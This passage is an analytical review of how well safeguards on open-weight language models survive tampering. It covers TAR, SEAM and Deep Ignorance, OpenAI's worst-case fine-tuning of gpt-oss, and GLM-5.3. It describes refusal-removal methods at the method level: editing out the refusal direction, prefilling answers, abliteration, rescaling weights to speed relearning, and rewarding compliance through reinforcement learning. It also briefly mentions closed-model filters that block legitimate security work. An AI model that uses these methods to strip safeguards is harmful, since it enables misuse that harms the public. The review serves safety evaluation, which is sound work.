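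The benchmark by Hossain and colleagues comes closer to simulating such an attacker. It automatically searches through 40 settings for each attack on each model. It included TAR and four other defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using the defence developers' published weights. At least one attack on each version pushed the StrongREJECT score above 0.74 with no more than a 10% loss of general ability. Jailbreak-tuning was usually the most damaging attack.

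### Attacks that involve no training

All four templates are designed for an attacker who fine-tunes the model. Someone with the weights can also edit them to suppress the refusal direction, or write the first words of a compliant answer and let the model continue. In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) tried both methods on models trained with TAR and SEAM.

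Editing was the more effective of the two. It removed most of SEAM's protection, which makes sense because SEAM penalizes attacks that follow a gradient, and editing doesn't follow one. TAR held up better, though its models still gave more harmful answers than before. Across the models and tests, the attacks succeeded between 16% and 96% of the time.

The exact figures for TAR are doubtful, because two of the paper's tables give success rates of 33% and 77% for what should be the same test. The counting method also favours the attacker, since a request counted as answered if any one of up to 96 edited versions complied. On SEAM, far fewer versions still worked nearly as well when the researchers chose them using separate prompts.

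*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning*, a study presented at the 2026 ICML conference, reached a similar conclusion with three other models, one with a self-destructive safeguard. Harmful answers increased substantially when the researchers supplied malicious instructions and the start of an answer, or suppressed the refusal signal. The researchers recommend testing models against changes to prompts, activations and weights before release.

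Kuo and colleagues also proposed adding simulated editing to the defensive training. This lowered the success of their attacks by 10% to 20%. Like TAR's patch, it helps against an attack the developer already knows about.

### Whether delay is worth having

Supporters of this research can argue that a defence need not be unbreakable to be useful. The TAR paper says that attackers can eventually get around its method, but that the method increases the effort they need at first. Qi and colleagues accept that such defences may do this in some cases. They point to burglary ratings for safes, such as TL-15, which certifies that a safe withstood an expert with common tools for 15 minutes. A buyer can use that rating because it specifies the tools and the time.

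How much a defence helps depends on how much the attack costs without it. *Badllama 3* put the cost of removing refusals from an ordinary 70-billion-parameter model at under $2.50. A defence that made this a hundred times more expensive would still leave it under $250. A factor of 10,000 would raise it to as much as $25,000, which would stop most individuals.

However, only one person has to pay to remove the safeguard, because others can use the same modified copy. If removal costs $25,000 and 1,000 people use the copy, that is $25 each. People do share such copies, as the spread of abliterated models shows. Raising the cost therefore helps most against attackers who can't find a suitable copy, for example because their purpose is unusual or the model is new. It may also delay the appearance of altered copies after a release, but none of these studies measured the delay.

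Delaying the loss of a safeguard could be more useful to honest developers, who aren't trying to remove it. A safeguard that survived a few hundred steps of ordinary fine-tuning would prevent some accidental losses, and Qi and colleagues say this would count as progress even if a determined attacker could still remove it. But the defence would have to pass tests for that purpose too, and RepNoise failed after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples.

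The case for delay is strongest if the defence leaves the model nearly as useful to ordinary users. TAR's loss of more than ten points of general knowledge is large for a protection that somebody may remove within days. A developer might reasonably accept that loss for a model with dangerous biological knowledge, but probably not for one whose worst use is writing spam.

### What a claim of resistance has to state

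A useful claim of tamper resistance must include a budget for the attacker, as a safe's rating does. The claim is that no attack of the stated kinds, within that budget, produces a model that is both harmful and capable.

A claim of tamper resistance has to specify whether it covers LoRA, weight editing and supplied response openings as well as full fine-tuning. If it omits an attack available to anyone, it may be true but is of little use to a developer judging the risk of publishing the weights.

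The budget has to cover every attempt. Someone who runs 1,000 steps with each of five seeds and keeps the most harmful model has used 5,000 steps. Steps also differ in size. The 3,375 steps in the study by Zloczower and colleagues processed 27,000 examples, counting repeats, while 1,000 steps in one of the attacks on TAR processed 64,000 texts. It would be fairer to compare attacks by computing time or money, and by the number of different examples the attacker has to collect.

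A fair test measures any loss of ability against the model without the defence. Otherwise a developer could make an attack look unsuccessful by releasing a weaker model. Zloczower and colleagues recommend running the same attack on an undefended copy, which also shows how much of the result is due to the defence.

Testers then need to try attacks that exceed the budget. An old check from research on attacks against image classifiers is to double an attack's length and see whether it succeeds more often. If it does, the shorter attack was too weak to show where the protection ends. *TamperTest* (Dahlgren and Muhamed, 2026) provides software that records a model's safety and abilities throughout fine-tuning, rather than only before and after, so a tester can see when the safeguard starts to fail.

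TAR's corrected results support a fairly narrow claim. For one Llama model with 8 billion weights, accuracy on biosecurity questions was close to guessing after most of the 500-step fine-tuning attacks that TAR's developers tried. The claim would have to exclude attacks that use LoRA, and the training lowered the model's general knowledge score by about 13 points.

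## The Deep Ignorance models, trained without dangerous knowledge

TAR and similar methods try to stop an attacker from extracting dangerous material that a model has already learned. A developer can instead remove the material from the training data, as Stability AI did with sexual images for Stable Diffusion 2.0. A language model that never learned the relevant virology would be little help in making a biological weapon, even if it answered every request.

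*Deep Ignorance* tests this idea. Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues from EleutherAI (a non-profit research group), the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several language models from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on data filtered to remove text related to biological threats. The models had 6.9 billion weights each and differed only in their training data, so any difference in their knowledge came from the filtering. None had been trained to chat or to refuse requests.

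### Filtering 400 million documents

The filter had two stages. The first stage searched the text of each document for 6,178 scientific terms, which a Llama model had extracted from papers that experts considered relevant to biological threats. About 92% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data.

On a test set that included ordinary web pages, the list flagged 98% of the relevant documents, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The researchers therefore fine-tuned ModernBERT, a small language model, to read the flagged documents and estimate how likely each was to be relevant. They set the threshold for removal at about 1%, so this stage also removed many harmless documents.

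To work out the cost, they counted arithmetic operations. Training took about 8.32 operations per weight for each token, and each model read 550 billion tokens:

$$C = 8.32 \times (6.86 \times 10^{9}) \times (5.50 \times 10^{11}) \approx 3.14 \times 10^{22}$$

Building and running both stages of the filter took $2.62 \times 10^{20}$ operations, or 0.83% of the compute used to train the model. About two thirds of those operations were used to run a large model that labeled and wrote examples for the classifier. That part doesn't grow with the amount of text to filter, so the percentage could be lower for a larger model.

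The researchers compared two main versions of the filter. The "strong" one used only the list and discarded every document it flagged, which was 8.4% of the documents in the main part of training and 9.4% in a shorter final part with more scientific text. The "weak" one did the same in the main part, but in the final part it kept flagged documents that the classifier judged harmless and removed 5% of the documents.

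### What the filtered models knew

The test consisted of the 1,273 biology questions in the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, the benchmark that FAR.AI used to measure the safety gap. Many of these questions can be answered from the options alone. Always choosing the longest of the four options gets 46% right, and three other models all answered the same 405 questions correctly without seeing the question.

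The researchers therefore also reported scores without those 405 questions. In a harder version, the model had to judge each answer without comparing it to the others. Guessing gets 25% right in every version.

| Test | No filter | Weak filter | Strong filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All biology questions | 52.8% | 41.2% | 39.9% |
| Without the guessable questions | 43.2% | 33.9% | 34.7% |
| Each answer judged separately | 36.3% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
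| General knowledge (MMLU) | 44.9% | 44.8% | 43.2% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 57.9% | 55.5% |

On the hardest version of the test, the filtered models did about as well as guessing. Their general ability hardly changed, although the filter had discarded millions of harmless documents. To check whether the filtered models scored badly because the filter had also removed practice questions, the researchers trained one filtered and one unfiltered model on nearly 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other subjects. Both improved by about two percentage points, which suggests that the filtered model did lack the knowledge.

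However, even the unfiltered model knew fairly little. It answered 52.8% of the biology questions correctly, compared with 72.4% for Llama 3.1 8B, a commercial model of similar size that Meta trained on far more data. The experiment can't show how much a filter would reduce the knowledge of a model that had many more chances to learn the same facts.

### Ten thousand steps of fine-tuning

The researchers then tried to teach the models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them on 24,453 papers about threat-related biology, including those the test questions were based on. Two passes over the papers took about 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. They ran this attack four times on each model, twice with full fine-tuning and twice with LoRA.

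According to EleutherAI's summary of *Deep Ignorance*, every model's score rose after the fine-tuning attack, but the filtered models still did noticeably worse than the unfiltered one. Filtering counts as tamper-resistant in the summary if the model's score stays below the unfiltered model's after the attack, which is a looser standard than keeping the score close to guessing. *Deep Ignorance* claims resistance to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning but plots the resulting scores only as curves, so it gives no exact figure for how much the models relearned.

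Filtering the training data withstood fine-tuning much better than circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its activations when dangerous material comes up. The two methods worked about equally well before fine-tuning, but a small amount of it brought the circuit-broken model's score back to the unfiltered level. Even fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles undid circuit breaking. The same articles did not change the filtered models' scores, so a company that adapts such a model for ordinary work is unlikely to restore the missing knowledge by accident.

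A malicious user could probably afford the attack. It took about 17 hours on two high-end processors, which would cost around $100 at an illustrative price of $3 per processor-hour. The 305 million tokens are about 1/1,800 of the text used to train the model. *Deep Ignorance* concedes that 10,000 steps is "not a very large amount".

"Deep Ignorance" suggests that the training data could be a bigger obstacle. It cost over $200,000 to make the proxy benchmark and its collections of papers, which cover other subjects as well as biology. A collection suitable for an attack might cost tens of thousands of dollars and need expert help. But the biology papers came from PubMed, a public database of medical research, so an attacker would mainly be paying an expert to pick the relevant papers.

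Restoring knowledge may take more computing in larger models. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports experiments on models that learn from protein sequences instead of text. The researchers removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 35 million to 3 billion weights. The larger models generally lost more of their ability with viral proteins, and restoring it took more computing. Fine-tuning on the missing proteins still brought almost all of it back. Each training step takes more computing in a larger model, so the increase does not prove that an attacker would need more data.

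### Supplying the missing facts

A model that lacks a fact can still use it when the prompt contains it. To test this, the researchers had Claude write 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of threat-related papers. The filtered models did little better than guessing when they saw only the question, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when they also saw the abstract. An AI agent that can search the web could find such text without the user's help.

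"Deep Ignorance" argues that the model adds little in such cases, because a person who can search for the text can also read it. This is reasonable for a single fact, but less convincing for a novice who has found twenty papers and needs help understanding how they fit together, since a filtered model may still be able to provide some of that help.

This limit could be useful for a hosted model. A provider could train a model without the dangerous material, then give approved scientists access to a database that contains it. Other users would get the same model without the database.

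Models with both the data filter and circuit breaking resisted answering even when the prompt included the abstract. They also did better than models with only one safeguard when an attacker put 16 solved questions in the prompt or disturbed the activations directly. But every combination failed when the attacker fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract, presumably because fine-tuning removes the circuit breaking and the abstract supplies the missing facts.

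The researchers also had Claude rewrite the threat-related papers with wrong facts, and mixed these versions into the last part of training. This slightly slowed the models' improvement on the multiple-choice test when they were trained on the real papers, but it often raised their scores on the other tests. The researchers suspect that even false biology made the models more familiar with the subject, which helped them guess.

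### Why it works for virology but not for insults

Casper and colleagues contrast whole fields of science with simpler tendencies, such as toxicity. O'Brien and Casper worked on both papers, so this contrast isn't independent support for the method.

Part of the evidence comes from two 1.7-billion-weight chat models that Maini and colleagues trained in 2025, one on ordinary data and one on data with toxic and harmful text removed. The *Deep Ignorance* researchers fine-tuned both on 3,900 harmful examples. The filtered model was only slightly more resistant on average, and it was considerably easier to mislead with examples of harmful answers in the prompt.

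Maini and colleagues had suggested that a model needs some understanding of harmful behaviour to avoid it. *Deep Ignorance* proposes that this applies to tendencies but not to knowledge. A model can write insults using words and grammar learned from harmless text, so an attacker can show it what kind of answer to give with a few examples. But a fact about a particular virus is precise and appears in a small share of documents, and the model usually can't work it out from other facts. An attacker who wants the model to know a thousand such facts has to supply most of them.

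This explanation fits the results, but the researchers offer it as a hypothesis. The comparison also has other differences, because the chat models were much smaller and came from another project, and the tests measured compliance instead of correct answers.

The filtered field also has to be large enough for filtering to work. Casper and colleagues report that filtering worked poorly for narrower scientific topics. One plausible reason is that a model trained on the rest of a field already has most of what it needs to learn the missing part. The strong filter avoided this by removing the surrounding biology along with the dangerous material, but this also removed much harmless text. Hacking may be harder to filter because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

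According to Casper and colleagues, OpenAI also filtered the training data of gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, but its researchers found the filter ineffective. Casper and colleagues don't give a cause, but they suggest that the success of filtering may depend heavily on how a developer does it. They note that developers often don't publish how much data they removed or how much computing they used for the filter. Without those details, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's filter missed too many documents or gpt-oss learned the same things from the remaining text.

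### Missing information and the speed of relearning

*Deep Ignorance* relies on the idea that a model without dangerous information will be slow to acquire it. Domenic Rosati, who led the earlier work on RepNoise, and his colleagues dispute this in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026). They argue that the amount of harmful information in a model's weights cannot by itself guarantee anything about how long an attack will take.

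They illustrate the point with a model that has a single weight, θ, and always outputs that weight. Its loss on an example with label *y* is

$$\ell(\theta, y) = \tfrac{1}{2}(\theta - y)^2$$

Suppose the developer trains it on five examples, one at a time. Four are safe and have the label 0. One is harmful and has a label *Y*, which is either 1 or −1 with equal probability. The weight starts at zero, and with a step size η of 0.5 each example moves it halfway towards that example's label. If *k* safe examples follow the harmful one, the weight ends at

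$$\theta = 0.5 \times 0.5^{k} \times Y$$

The weight ends at 0.5*Y* if the harmful example comes last, and at 0.03125*Y* if it comes first, because the four safe examples then halve it four times. In both cases the sign of the weight θ shows what *Y* was, so the weight holds the same information about the harmful example.

An attacker now fine-tunes the model on the harmful example with a step size γ of 0.1. Each step closes a tenth of the gap between θ and *Y*, which multiplies the loss by 0.9², or 0.81. If the attack succeeds once the loss is no higher than 0.005, the number of steps is

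$$\text{steps} = \left\lceil \frac{\ln(\ell_{\text{start}} / 0.005)}{-2 \ln 0.9} \right\rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up.

| Harmful example | Weight at release | Loss at release | Steps to recover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last of five | 0.5*Y* | 0.125 | 16 |
| First of five | 0.03125*Y* | 0.469 | 22 |
| Left out | 0 | 0.5 | 22 |

Moving the harmful example from last to first adds six steps, even though the training data contains the same information. Leaving the example out adds no more steps than putting it first. Rosati and colleagues found a similar effect of order in a small language model with 160 million weights, which generally relearned a task faster when the task had first appeared late in training.

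In another of their examples, a more extreme one, the released model has no information about the harmful task, but an attacker recovers the ability in a single step. The model already recognises the relevant feature of the input, and changing one weight makes it act on that feature. A filtered language model could be partly similar if its ordinary scientific training had already prepared it for the missing field.

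But these models have only one thing to learn. *Deep Ignorance* predicts that relearning will be slow because the attacker must supply many separate facts, and a model with one weight can't represent that situation. The examples disprove a general guarantee, but they don't show how long the attack would take on a real model.

### The same model with rescaled weights

Rosati and colleagues also tested the *Deep Ignorance* models themselves. They used the fact that different sets of weights can produce exactly the same outputs. Suppose part of a model multiplies two weights, *a* and *b*, and only the product affects the output. After one small step of gradient descent, the new product is roughly

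$$a'b' \approx ab - \eta g\,(a^2 + b^2)$$

where *g* is the slope of the loss with respect to the product. If *a* and *b* are both 1, the bracket equals 2. If *a* is 4 and *b* is 1/4, the product is still 1, but the bracket is about 16, so the same step changes the output eight times as much. The model behaves identically before fine-tuning and learns much faster during it.

Language models contain many such pairs in their attention layers, which compare each token with others in the text. Rosati and colleagues multiplied one half of each pair by a constant and divided the other half by the same constant. This took one pass over those weights and no training data. They then fine-tuned the models on 1,173 of the biology questions for 293 updates and kept 100 for testing.

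| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on the 100 test questions | Updates to reach 60% on training questions (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% | 125 |
| Strong filter | 58.5% | 45.3% | 150 |
| Strong filter, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% | 125 |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% | 225 |

With rescaling, the filtered model did as well on the training questions as the unfiltered one. Rescaling the unfiltered model in the other direction made it look more resistant than the filtered model, even though it had been trained on all the dangerous text. Rosati and colleagues conclude that the resistance reported in *Deep Ignorance* came from how the weights happened to be scaled, and that filtering may add little or none. Later in the paper, they limit this conclusion to their own runs and accept that filtering can slow an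 attack.

The careful version is better supported. Matching accuracy on the training questions could partly reflect memorisation, and the filtered model remained six points behind on the test questions. That gap is too uncertain to prove much either way, because there were only 100 questions and three runs per model, and test scores varied by several points between runs. The researchers also didn't try speeding up the unfiltered model, which is the most important comparison. They only slowed it down, but an attacker who can speed up the filtered model can presumably speed up the unfiltered one too. If the unfiltered model also learned faster after rescaling, the filter's advantage might reappear.

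The attack also lasted only 293 updates, compared with about 10,000 in the original, and it used test questions instead of scientific papers. The questions included the guessable ones, so the models could have improved partly by learning to spot the right answer without knowing any biology. The theorem that describes the effect of rescaling throughout an attack covers plain gradient descent, which Rosati and colleagues used, but they note that other ways of updating the weights need their own analysis.

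Even so, rescaling raised the filtered model's test score by almost nine points with negligible effort. A developer who claims that a filter withstands a certain number of steps should therefore let the attacker rescale the weights first. The *Deep Ignorance* researchers had thought that stronger attacks than theirs probably existed, and EleutherAI had invited others to look for them. Repeating the original 10,000-step attack on both models, each with the scaling that makes it learn fastest, would show how much of the resistance comes from the missing knowledge.

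The same test would be useful for methods that build on filtering. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, trained models on filtered data but regularly interrupted the training with updates that made the model worse at predicting medical text, their stand-in for dangerous knowledge. An attacker needed over 20 times as much medical text as with filtering alone to bring a model with a billion weights up to the level of an unfiltered one. These updates change the weights directly, so some of the added resistance could come from how the weights are scaled, which an attacker may be able to reverse without any medical text.

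## gpt-oss and the decision to release weights

Developers must decide whether to release a model's weights when nobody can yet say with confidence how long its safeguards will last. OpenAI faced this decision in August 2025 with gpt-oss, a pair of open-weight reasoning models with about 117 billion and 21 billion parameters. It had trained them to refuse harmful requests and had filtered some biological material out of their training data, though the filtering apparently had little effect. OpenAI based its decision on tests that assumed attackers would remove the refusals and measured what the model could then do for them.

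Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe these tests in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Developers had usually assessed open models by reporting how often the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues object that these figures reveal little about a version that somebody has trained further.

### OpenAI as the attacker

The researchers imagined an attacker with technical skill, good training software, specialist data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. The attacker could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch but could train it a good deal further. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million processor-hours. At an illustrative $3 per hour, that is about $6.3 million, so the attacker's budget was large even compared with the cost of training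 the model. By comparison, Lermen and colleagues had removed Llama 2's refusals for under $200.

The researchers attacked only the larger model, in two steps. They first used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely, and they rewarded answers that complied with unsafe requests. Afterwards the model refused almost nothing and kept its general abilities. They then trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in hacking, using the software OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. This second step goes beyond the safety gap measure, which compares a model with and without its refusals but adds no new ability.

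In simplified form, the researchers were estimating

$$C^{*} = \max_{a \in A} C(a(\theta))$$

Here θ stands for the released weights, $a(\theta)$ for the model after an attack *a*, and *C* for its dangerous ability. *A* is the set of attacks the imagined attacker could afford. OpenAI then made two comparisons:

$$C^{*} < T_{\text{High}} \qquad \text{and} \qquad C^{*} - C_{\text{open}} \text{ is small}$$

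$T_{\text{High}}$ is the "High" level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. In biology, a model reaches this level if it can give novices meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. $C_{\text{open}}$ is the ability of the best open model already available to download, so subtracting it from the new model's ability measures how much danger the release would add. In practice, *C* was a set of test scores that a committee judged together.

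### Biology

OpenAI's four main biology tests had scores from human experts for comparison. The experts on the last three held doctorates.

| Test | Expert score | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against the experts | Against o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | about 20% | Higher | Lower |
| Practical knowledge that is rarely written down | 63% (strong individual), 80% (consensus) | Between the two | One point higher |
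| Errors in published laboratory procedures | 54% | Lower | Lower |
| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | 36.4% | Lower | Lower |

The released gpt-oss scored zero on the long written answers because it refused to give them. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and training the model to use a web browser. Removing refusals is cheap, so an attacker with a much smaller budget could probably get part of the same gain. The fine-tuned model was still worse than the experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, although the researchers had made extra training material for that task.

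The researchers compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's o3, a closed reasoning model that the company had judged to be below High. They used a version of o3 without refusals to imitate an attacker who gets around them. On the test of practical knowledge, o3 ranks first in OpenAI's model card, but gpt-oss scores one point higher in the study. The study used a version of gpt-oss from shortly before its release, which may explain the difference.

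SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risk, helped run four further tests. On average, the fine-tuned gpt-oss did about as well as o3 on these tests, and three to five points better than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. The statement that gpt-oss remained below o3 therefore fits OpenAI's own tests better than SecureBio's.

After fine-tuning, gpt-oss was usually the strongest open model, though often only slightly. On the long written answers, it was within the margin of error of DeepSeek R1, Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2. It did clearly better than all three on the unpublished procedures, even before the extra training. The researchers did not fine-tune the other models, so the comparison probably overstates how much gpt-oss added.

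Two other companies released Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking that summer, while OpenAI was still testing gpt-oss. Until then, R1 had been the main open competitor in the comparison. The finding that gpt-oss would not significantly advance the abilities of open models therefore depended partly on these two releases.

### Hacking

For hacking, the researchers used capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which a player breaks into a practice system to find a hidden piece of text. They trained the model on 264 easier challenges and tested it on professional ones. The model got several attempts at each, and the score was the share it solved at least once:

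$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[1-(1-p_i)^k\right]$$

*N* is the number of challenges, *k* the number of attempts, and $p_i$ the chance of solving challenge *i* in one attempt. If that chance is 1%, twelve attempts give an 11% chance of success, and 367 attempts give about 97%.

With twelve attempts, the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored three percentage points below o3 on the professional challenges. It may have improved slightly on the original gpt-oss, but the difference was within the margin of error. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each challenge to solve 75% of them. Someone searching public source code for flaws could make that many attempts, but an intruder on a live system would risk being discovered.

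OpenAI also built five simulated networks that require a sequence of steps, and no model completed any of them without hints. The attack on gpt-oss had fewer ways to improve performance here than in biology, because the original model never refused these tasks and browsing turned up something useful only 4% of the time. The model mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly, misusing tools and abandoning good approaches too early. Other methods of improving its performance, including choosing among several possible next steps, added at most four points.

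### The outside review and the decision

OpenAI asked three outside parties to check the method: SecureBio, METR (which evaluates the abilities of AI systems) and the computer scientist Daniel Kang. They received an early draft, unpublished details of the training and tests, and an hour to question the researchers, and they made 22 recommendations. OpenAI acted on 11, including 9 of the 12 that the reviewers called highly urgent. For example, it added training material on laboratory errors and created the test with unpublished procedures so that a model could not have found the answers online.

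OpenAI lists the three urgent recommendations from reviewers that it turned down. One was to give the model several tries in every test and keep the best result. Another was to stop counting the published laboratory procedures towards the thresholds, which OpenAI said would have left a large gap. The third seems to concern attackers who use a closed model for whatever it will answer and an open one for the rest. OpenAI replied that closed models rarely refused its mostly harmless test questions, so the comparison would show little. That is true of those questions, but a real attacker would ask harmful ones, so the reply doesn't answer the reviewers' concern.

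This review assessed the method without repeating the attack, though SecureBio's tests gave some independent evidence on the results. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, an internal committee, concluded that even the fine-tuned gpt-oss did not reach the High level in biology or hacking. The company published the weights on 5 August 2025 but did not release the fine-tuned versions.

### What a worst-case test can miss

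OpenAI had better training software and more experience than almost any attacker in 2025, so its tests may well have overstated what most people could do with gpt-oss at the time. But released weights can't be recalled, and attackers' tools improve. gpt-oss often failed at hacking because it handled tools and time badly, and later software for running agents may correct some of that without changing the weights. Wallace and colleagues used simple agent software, and they note that dividing the work among several agents has improved results elsewhere.

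An attacker such as a government could also pay for far more data and computing than the study assumed, including further pretraining on the material OpenAI had filtered out. The study did not test this. But a government with those resources might train its own model instead of using gpt-oss.

The tests covered only part of the possible harm. OpenAI left fraud, extremist propaganda and sexual abuse out of the malicious fine-tuning. It also left out AI self-improvement, the third danger in its framework, because gpt-oss was far from the threshold. Most of the biology questions were harmless stand-ins for dangerous ones, and no novice tried to carry out a plan with the model's help. The results are therefore better evidence of what the model knows than of how much it would help a novice do harm.

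The comparison with other open models can miss risk that builds up over successive releases. Suppose the best open model scores 45 on some test and a score of 60 would be dangerous. If each new release adds three points, five releases reach 60, and every developer can truthfully say that its own model added little. Wallace and colleagues recognise this and say developers should also consider the absolute level of risk. They expect that even small open models could reach High if progress continues, and that releasing them safely would then require new methods.

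### How far open models are behind

The time this leaves depends on how quickly open models catch up with closed ones. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that open models trailed closed ones in hacking ability by four to seven months. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, matched Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February, on narrow tasks and Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, on longer ones. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

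The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) reached similar results in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). It rated the model's hacking ability level with Opus 4.6, a lag of about four months, and its overall ability level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, a lag of about six months.

A short lag between hosted and open models makes it harder for open models to pass the kind of test OpenAI ran on gpt-oss. In July 2025, OpenAI was already treating ChatGPT agent, a hosted product, as High in biology. It could deploy that product because it controlled the filters and the accounts. A downloadable model with the same ability would have failed the test's first comparison. If open models follow within months, their developers will soon have to choose between withholding the weights and accepting a danger that the test was meant to rule out.

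The lag between closed and open models also gives defenders time to prepare. When a closed model can find a new kind of software flaw, its developer can let trusted organisations use it first, so that they can find and repair what they can before an open model catches up.

### Lower limits for open models

In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) give developers of open models a procedure for deciding whether to release weights. The co-authors come from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation concerned with AI safety, and Z.AI, the company behind GLM. Because developers of open models cannot rely on system-level safeguards such as filters, identity checks and monitoring, they call testing the model under adversarial fine-tuning a necessary step before release.

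Tse and colleagues go further than OpenAI did with gpt-oss. OpenAI measured the model after an attack but held it to the same High threshold that it uses for hosted models. They would treat an open model as dangerous at a lower level of ability, measured as released, than a hosted one. Part of this difference disappears if the developer measures the model after fine-tuning. Suppose a hosted model may score up to 60 and fine-tuning adds 10 points. An open model that scores 50 as released would reach that limit after fine-tuning. A developer who also wants a margin for better tools and unobservable misuse would need a lower limit for the released model, perhaps 45.

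These numbers are invented, and the framework gives no figure for how much lower the limit should be. Developers instead make an overall judgement based on four things: where people will use the model, who might misuse it, what it can do, and how well society can withstand the harm. The same model could therefore be acceptable in one year but not in another, depending on how well hospitals or software companies can defend themselves at the time. The approach is sensible, but two developers could apply it to the same model and reach opposite decisions.

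The judgement places a model in one of three zones. A developer may publish the weights of a "green" model, but only if the risk is acceptable both for the original and for versions that others have altered. The developer should restrict the release of a "yellow" model or release it gradually, for example to vetted researchers first, and suspend the release of a "red" model. Tse and colleagues concede that many of the usual measures for yellow models stop working once the weights are public. A gradual release can give defenders time, but after the last stage the model is as open as any other open-weight model.

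The framework also groups possible attackers by their resources, from ordinary users to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. These divisions matter less than they seem to, because ordinary users can download copies that better-resourced groups have altered.

### GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and said it would hold the weights back for two weeks. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company wanted the time to test and strengthen its controls, because the model had become so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. In *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026), a researcher at Concordia AI, which works with Z.ai, said this was the first time, to their knowledge, that a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds.

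According to the same article, Z.ai had added one system to screen risky requests and another to monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Of these protections, only the trained refusals stay with a downloaded copy.

The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 28 August, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026). Vetted security partners had evaluated the model before then. Tse and colleagues present the release as an example of good staged practice. They do not say whether the evaluations included fine-tuning the model or editing out its refusals, so it is unclear from their account whether GLM-5.3 passed the test that the framework calls necessary.

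A competitor, Anthropic, did publish a test of an altered copy of GLM-5.3. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report Anthropic's finding that simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, adds that Anthropic made an abliterated version, which refused less and could still do most ordinary tasks. In a test of attacks on the Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 produced a complete working exploit in 50 of 410 attempts, and Claude Mythos Preview produced one in 56. Anthropic had announced Claude Mythos Preview about five months before publishing these results and released it only to selected users.

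Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in the conclusion that weights should stay private. Fasano and colleagues say the attacks that worked on GLM-5.3 failed against Claude with its safeguards on. That compares a model whose filters anyone can remove with one whose filters Anthropic runs, so it supports the case for hosting but doesn't show that Claude's trained refusals are stronger. They also quote CAISI's assessment, which ranks GLM-5.3 as the most capable open-weight model at hacking.

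CAISI also tested Kimi K3, a later model from Moonshot AI, and found it better at hacking than GLM-5.2. Such a score is a lower limit on what an attacker could get from the weights, because further training might raise it. Other developers have disclosed little about such training; *The Safety Gap Toolkit* reported this of Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (*Beyond the Binary*, 2025) observe that Meta released its most advanced open models that year without a public assessment against its own safety framework.

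Z.ai tried to keep some control over GLM-5.3 through its licence. IlSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* reports that certain companies that host the model for others must undergo a security review by Z.ai if their revenue exceeds a set limit. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* says the model uses the permissive MIT licence, but KIberblick says it does not. Reviewing hosts could matter because most people would have to rent access to GLM-5.3, which needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, whereas gpt-oss-120b fits on one processor with 80 gigabytes. But a small start-up that sells an edited version may fall below the revenue limit, and a criminal would ignore the licence.

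### The dispute over open weights

In July 2026, more than 70 companies signed a letter defending open weights. Much of the case for open weights concerns security. Defenders can run an open model on their own computers, adapt it to their systems and keep sensitive data in-house. They also depend less on a few providers, whose filters may stop legitimate work if they can't distinguish an investigator from an intruder. Someone who holds the weights can work around that problem. Investigators at Hugging Face turned to open models when the safeguards of closed ones blocked their work.

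Tse and colleagues also point to benefits outside security. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings, other developers can build on it cheaply, and people can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect. Open weights also spread power over AI beyond a few companies and countries. Casper and others have used open models for much of the research on safeguards, including the tests of TAR and *Deep Ignorance*, which required access to the weights.

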